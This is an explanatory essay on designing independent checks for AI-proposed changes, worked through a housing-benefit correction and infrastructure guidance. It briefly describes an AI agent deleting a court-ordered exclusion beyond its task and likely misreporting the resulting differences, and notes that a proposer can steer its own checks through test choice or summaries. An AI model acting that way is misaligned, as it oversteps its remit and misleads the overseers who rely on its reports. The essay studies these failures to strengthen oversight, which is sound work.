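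Using separate models helps somewhat, particularly if they come from different developers, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer. A person probably adds more than another model does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But people and models can find the same cases hard. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of breast scans, where the lesions that radiologists struggle to diagnose are also difficult for AI.

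The proposer must not be able to influence the check either. An agent can influence a check without changing the checker's code, for instance by choosing the test cases, setting the tolerance or writing the summary that the reviewer reads.

An agency can measure how much its checks overlap by planting errors and recording which checks miss each one. Suppose two checks each miss 10 of 100 planted errors. If the checks are independent, about one error should get past both. If six do, the second check adds little. The agency should repeat the test whenever it changes a model. Very low miss rates are hard to confirm. By the rule of three, to show that all the checks together miss no more than 0.1% of errors, the agency would need to plant about 3,000 and have none get past every check. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*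 that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

### One correction, taken through every check

Suppose a housing benefit pays €6,000 a year, minus 50 cents for every euro a household earns above €10,000. Families can first deduct childcare costs from their earnings. Parliament raised the limit on this deduction from €3,000 to €4,000 a year, but nobody updated the old program. As a result, 8,000 of the 200,000 households on the benefit get up to €500 a year too little.

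An AI agent finds the mistake and proposes a correction. In the same edit, it deletes a line it assumes is leftover code. That line excludes fostering payments from earnings because a court ordered it, and 60 households depend on the exclusion.

A lawyer who has not seen the agent's explanation first works out fifty cases from the statute, and any result that differs from the new code's stops the change. This would catch a misread limit but not the deleted line, because the fostering exemption is not in the statute.

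Analysts then run the old and new rules on survey households. They expect the change to cost up to €4 million a year, and would stop it if the total were much higher or if any household lost money. But if the survey includes 2,000 households on the benefit, there is a 55% chance that none of them is like the 60.

The parallel run is the best chance of finding the deletion. When engineers put last year's claims through both versions, they should see 8,000 increases, all predictable from the families' childcare bills. They will also see 60 decreases that the new limit can't explain. Engineers will block the deletion if they reject the change over any unexplained difference, but not if they tolerate unexplained differences in up to 0.1% of accounts, because 60 households are only 0.03% of the total.

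An official now has to find out why 60 payments fell. They should examine the cases directly, because an agent that mistook the line for leftover code may well describe the differences as errors in the old data. If nobody can explain the line, it should stay in the code.

Before release, reviewers ask what the agency could undo. It can top up a payment that was too low, but by then a foster family may have lost its home. Recovering money from overpaid families who have already spent it can do serious harm, as Robodebt did. If staff have not rehearsed returning to the old program, the release should wait.

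The agency then applies the correction to a random 1% of households, about 80 of which should receive more money. It would halt this stage if the number of wrong payments reached a limit agreed in advance. The stage could reveal problems outside the program, such as a council's computer that rejects the new amounts. It is unlikely to reveal the deletion, because the group will probably include at most one foster household.

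Some faults would get past all of these checks. Suppose the childcare field in the agency's records holds monthly bills for older claims and four-weekly bills for newer ones, and the program multiplies both by 12. Families who pay every four weeks pay 13 times a year, so the program undercounts their costs by about 8%. Both versions of the program read that field, and so does the official. The lawyer's cases start from an annual figure that nobody checks. The agency would have to compare its records with nursery invoices from a sample of families to find this common-cause failure.

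The agency could also make its checks depend on one another without noticing. If one model chooses the lawyer's cases, sorts the differences in the parallel run and summarises them for the official, a single misunderstanding by that model can get past all three checks.

### What official guidance asks for

The joint guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies covers operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Its four principles are to understand AI, decide whether the task needs it, govern and test it, and build in oversight and failsafes. The agencies state that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". If an AI only gives advice, its recommendations should go through the operator's existing process for approving changes. If it controls equipment directly, the agencies want points where a person can intervene and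 a way to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control.

They also suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors, which provide separate data. But none of the four principles covers how often an operator's checks fail together. Hauge and colleagues note that Norwegian petroleum rules address this more directly by requiring "sufficient independence" between safety barriers.

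North American grid operators have less guidance. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations is only advisory, and NERC does not appear to have replaced it. NERC's cyber-security standards are binding, but almost all of them predate generative AI and neither encourage nor forbid it, according to a post on Energy Central. The May 2026 guideline described in Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* covers data centres as heavy users of electricity, not AI in control rooms.

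### When another check does more harm than good

Every check also stops some good changes. If three checks each wrongly reject 5% of them, together they reject about 14%. In the batch of 1,000 proposals, the agency would turn away about 135 good changes along with 49 bad ones, so nearly three quarters of its rejections would be mistakes.

Delay also leaves known faults unfixed. Families go without up to €333,000 for each month spent vetting the benefit correction, and back payments may come too late for some of them. PHP's developers left a dangerous flaw open for months partly because they feared choosing the wrong fix.

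Extra checks can make existing ones worse, because reviewers may relax when they know someone else will look. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 10% of bad changes, but two who rely on each other miss 35% each. Together they miss about 12%, even if their errors are independent.

An extra check is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the harm caused by the delay. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the benefit correction still contains a serious fault, which would do €1 million of lasting harm, and another month of review has a 50% chance of finding it. The review would then prevent €10,000 of expected harm. If even 5% of the €333,000 withheld that month turns into lasting hardship, the delay does more harm than the review prevents.

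Agencies can't do this calculation for every proposal, so they need a simpler rule. The rule could be based on how bad the worst plausible outcome is and whether anyone could still undo it once it was discovered.

| Worst plausible harm | Can still be undone when discovered | Cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Automatic tests and a log, with people auditing a sample | One check on separate data and a reviewer's approval |
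| Large | The same, plus a staged release and a rehearsed way back | At least two checks that share no data, model or staff, a full-length review and a small first stage |

Someone other than the proposer should decide where a change belongs in the table and consider the combined risk of the whole batch. If 1,000 changes each have an independent 0.1% chance of doing serious harm, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

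The rule also gives agencies a reason to split proposals up. Raising the childcare limit pays families what they are already entitled to by law, so the agency should release that correction as soon as the parallel run and the official's review are finished. Deleting the fostering line could cause some of the 60 households to lose their homes, and its only benefit is tidier code, so the agency should send that part back.
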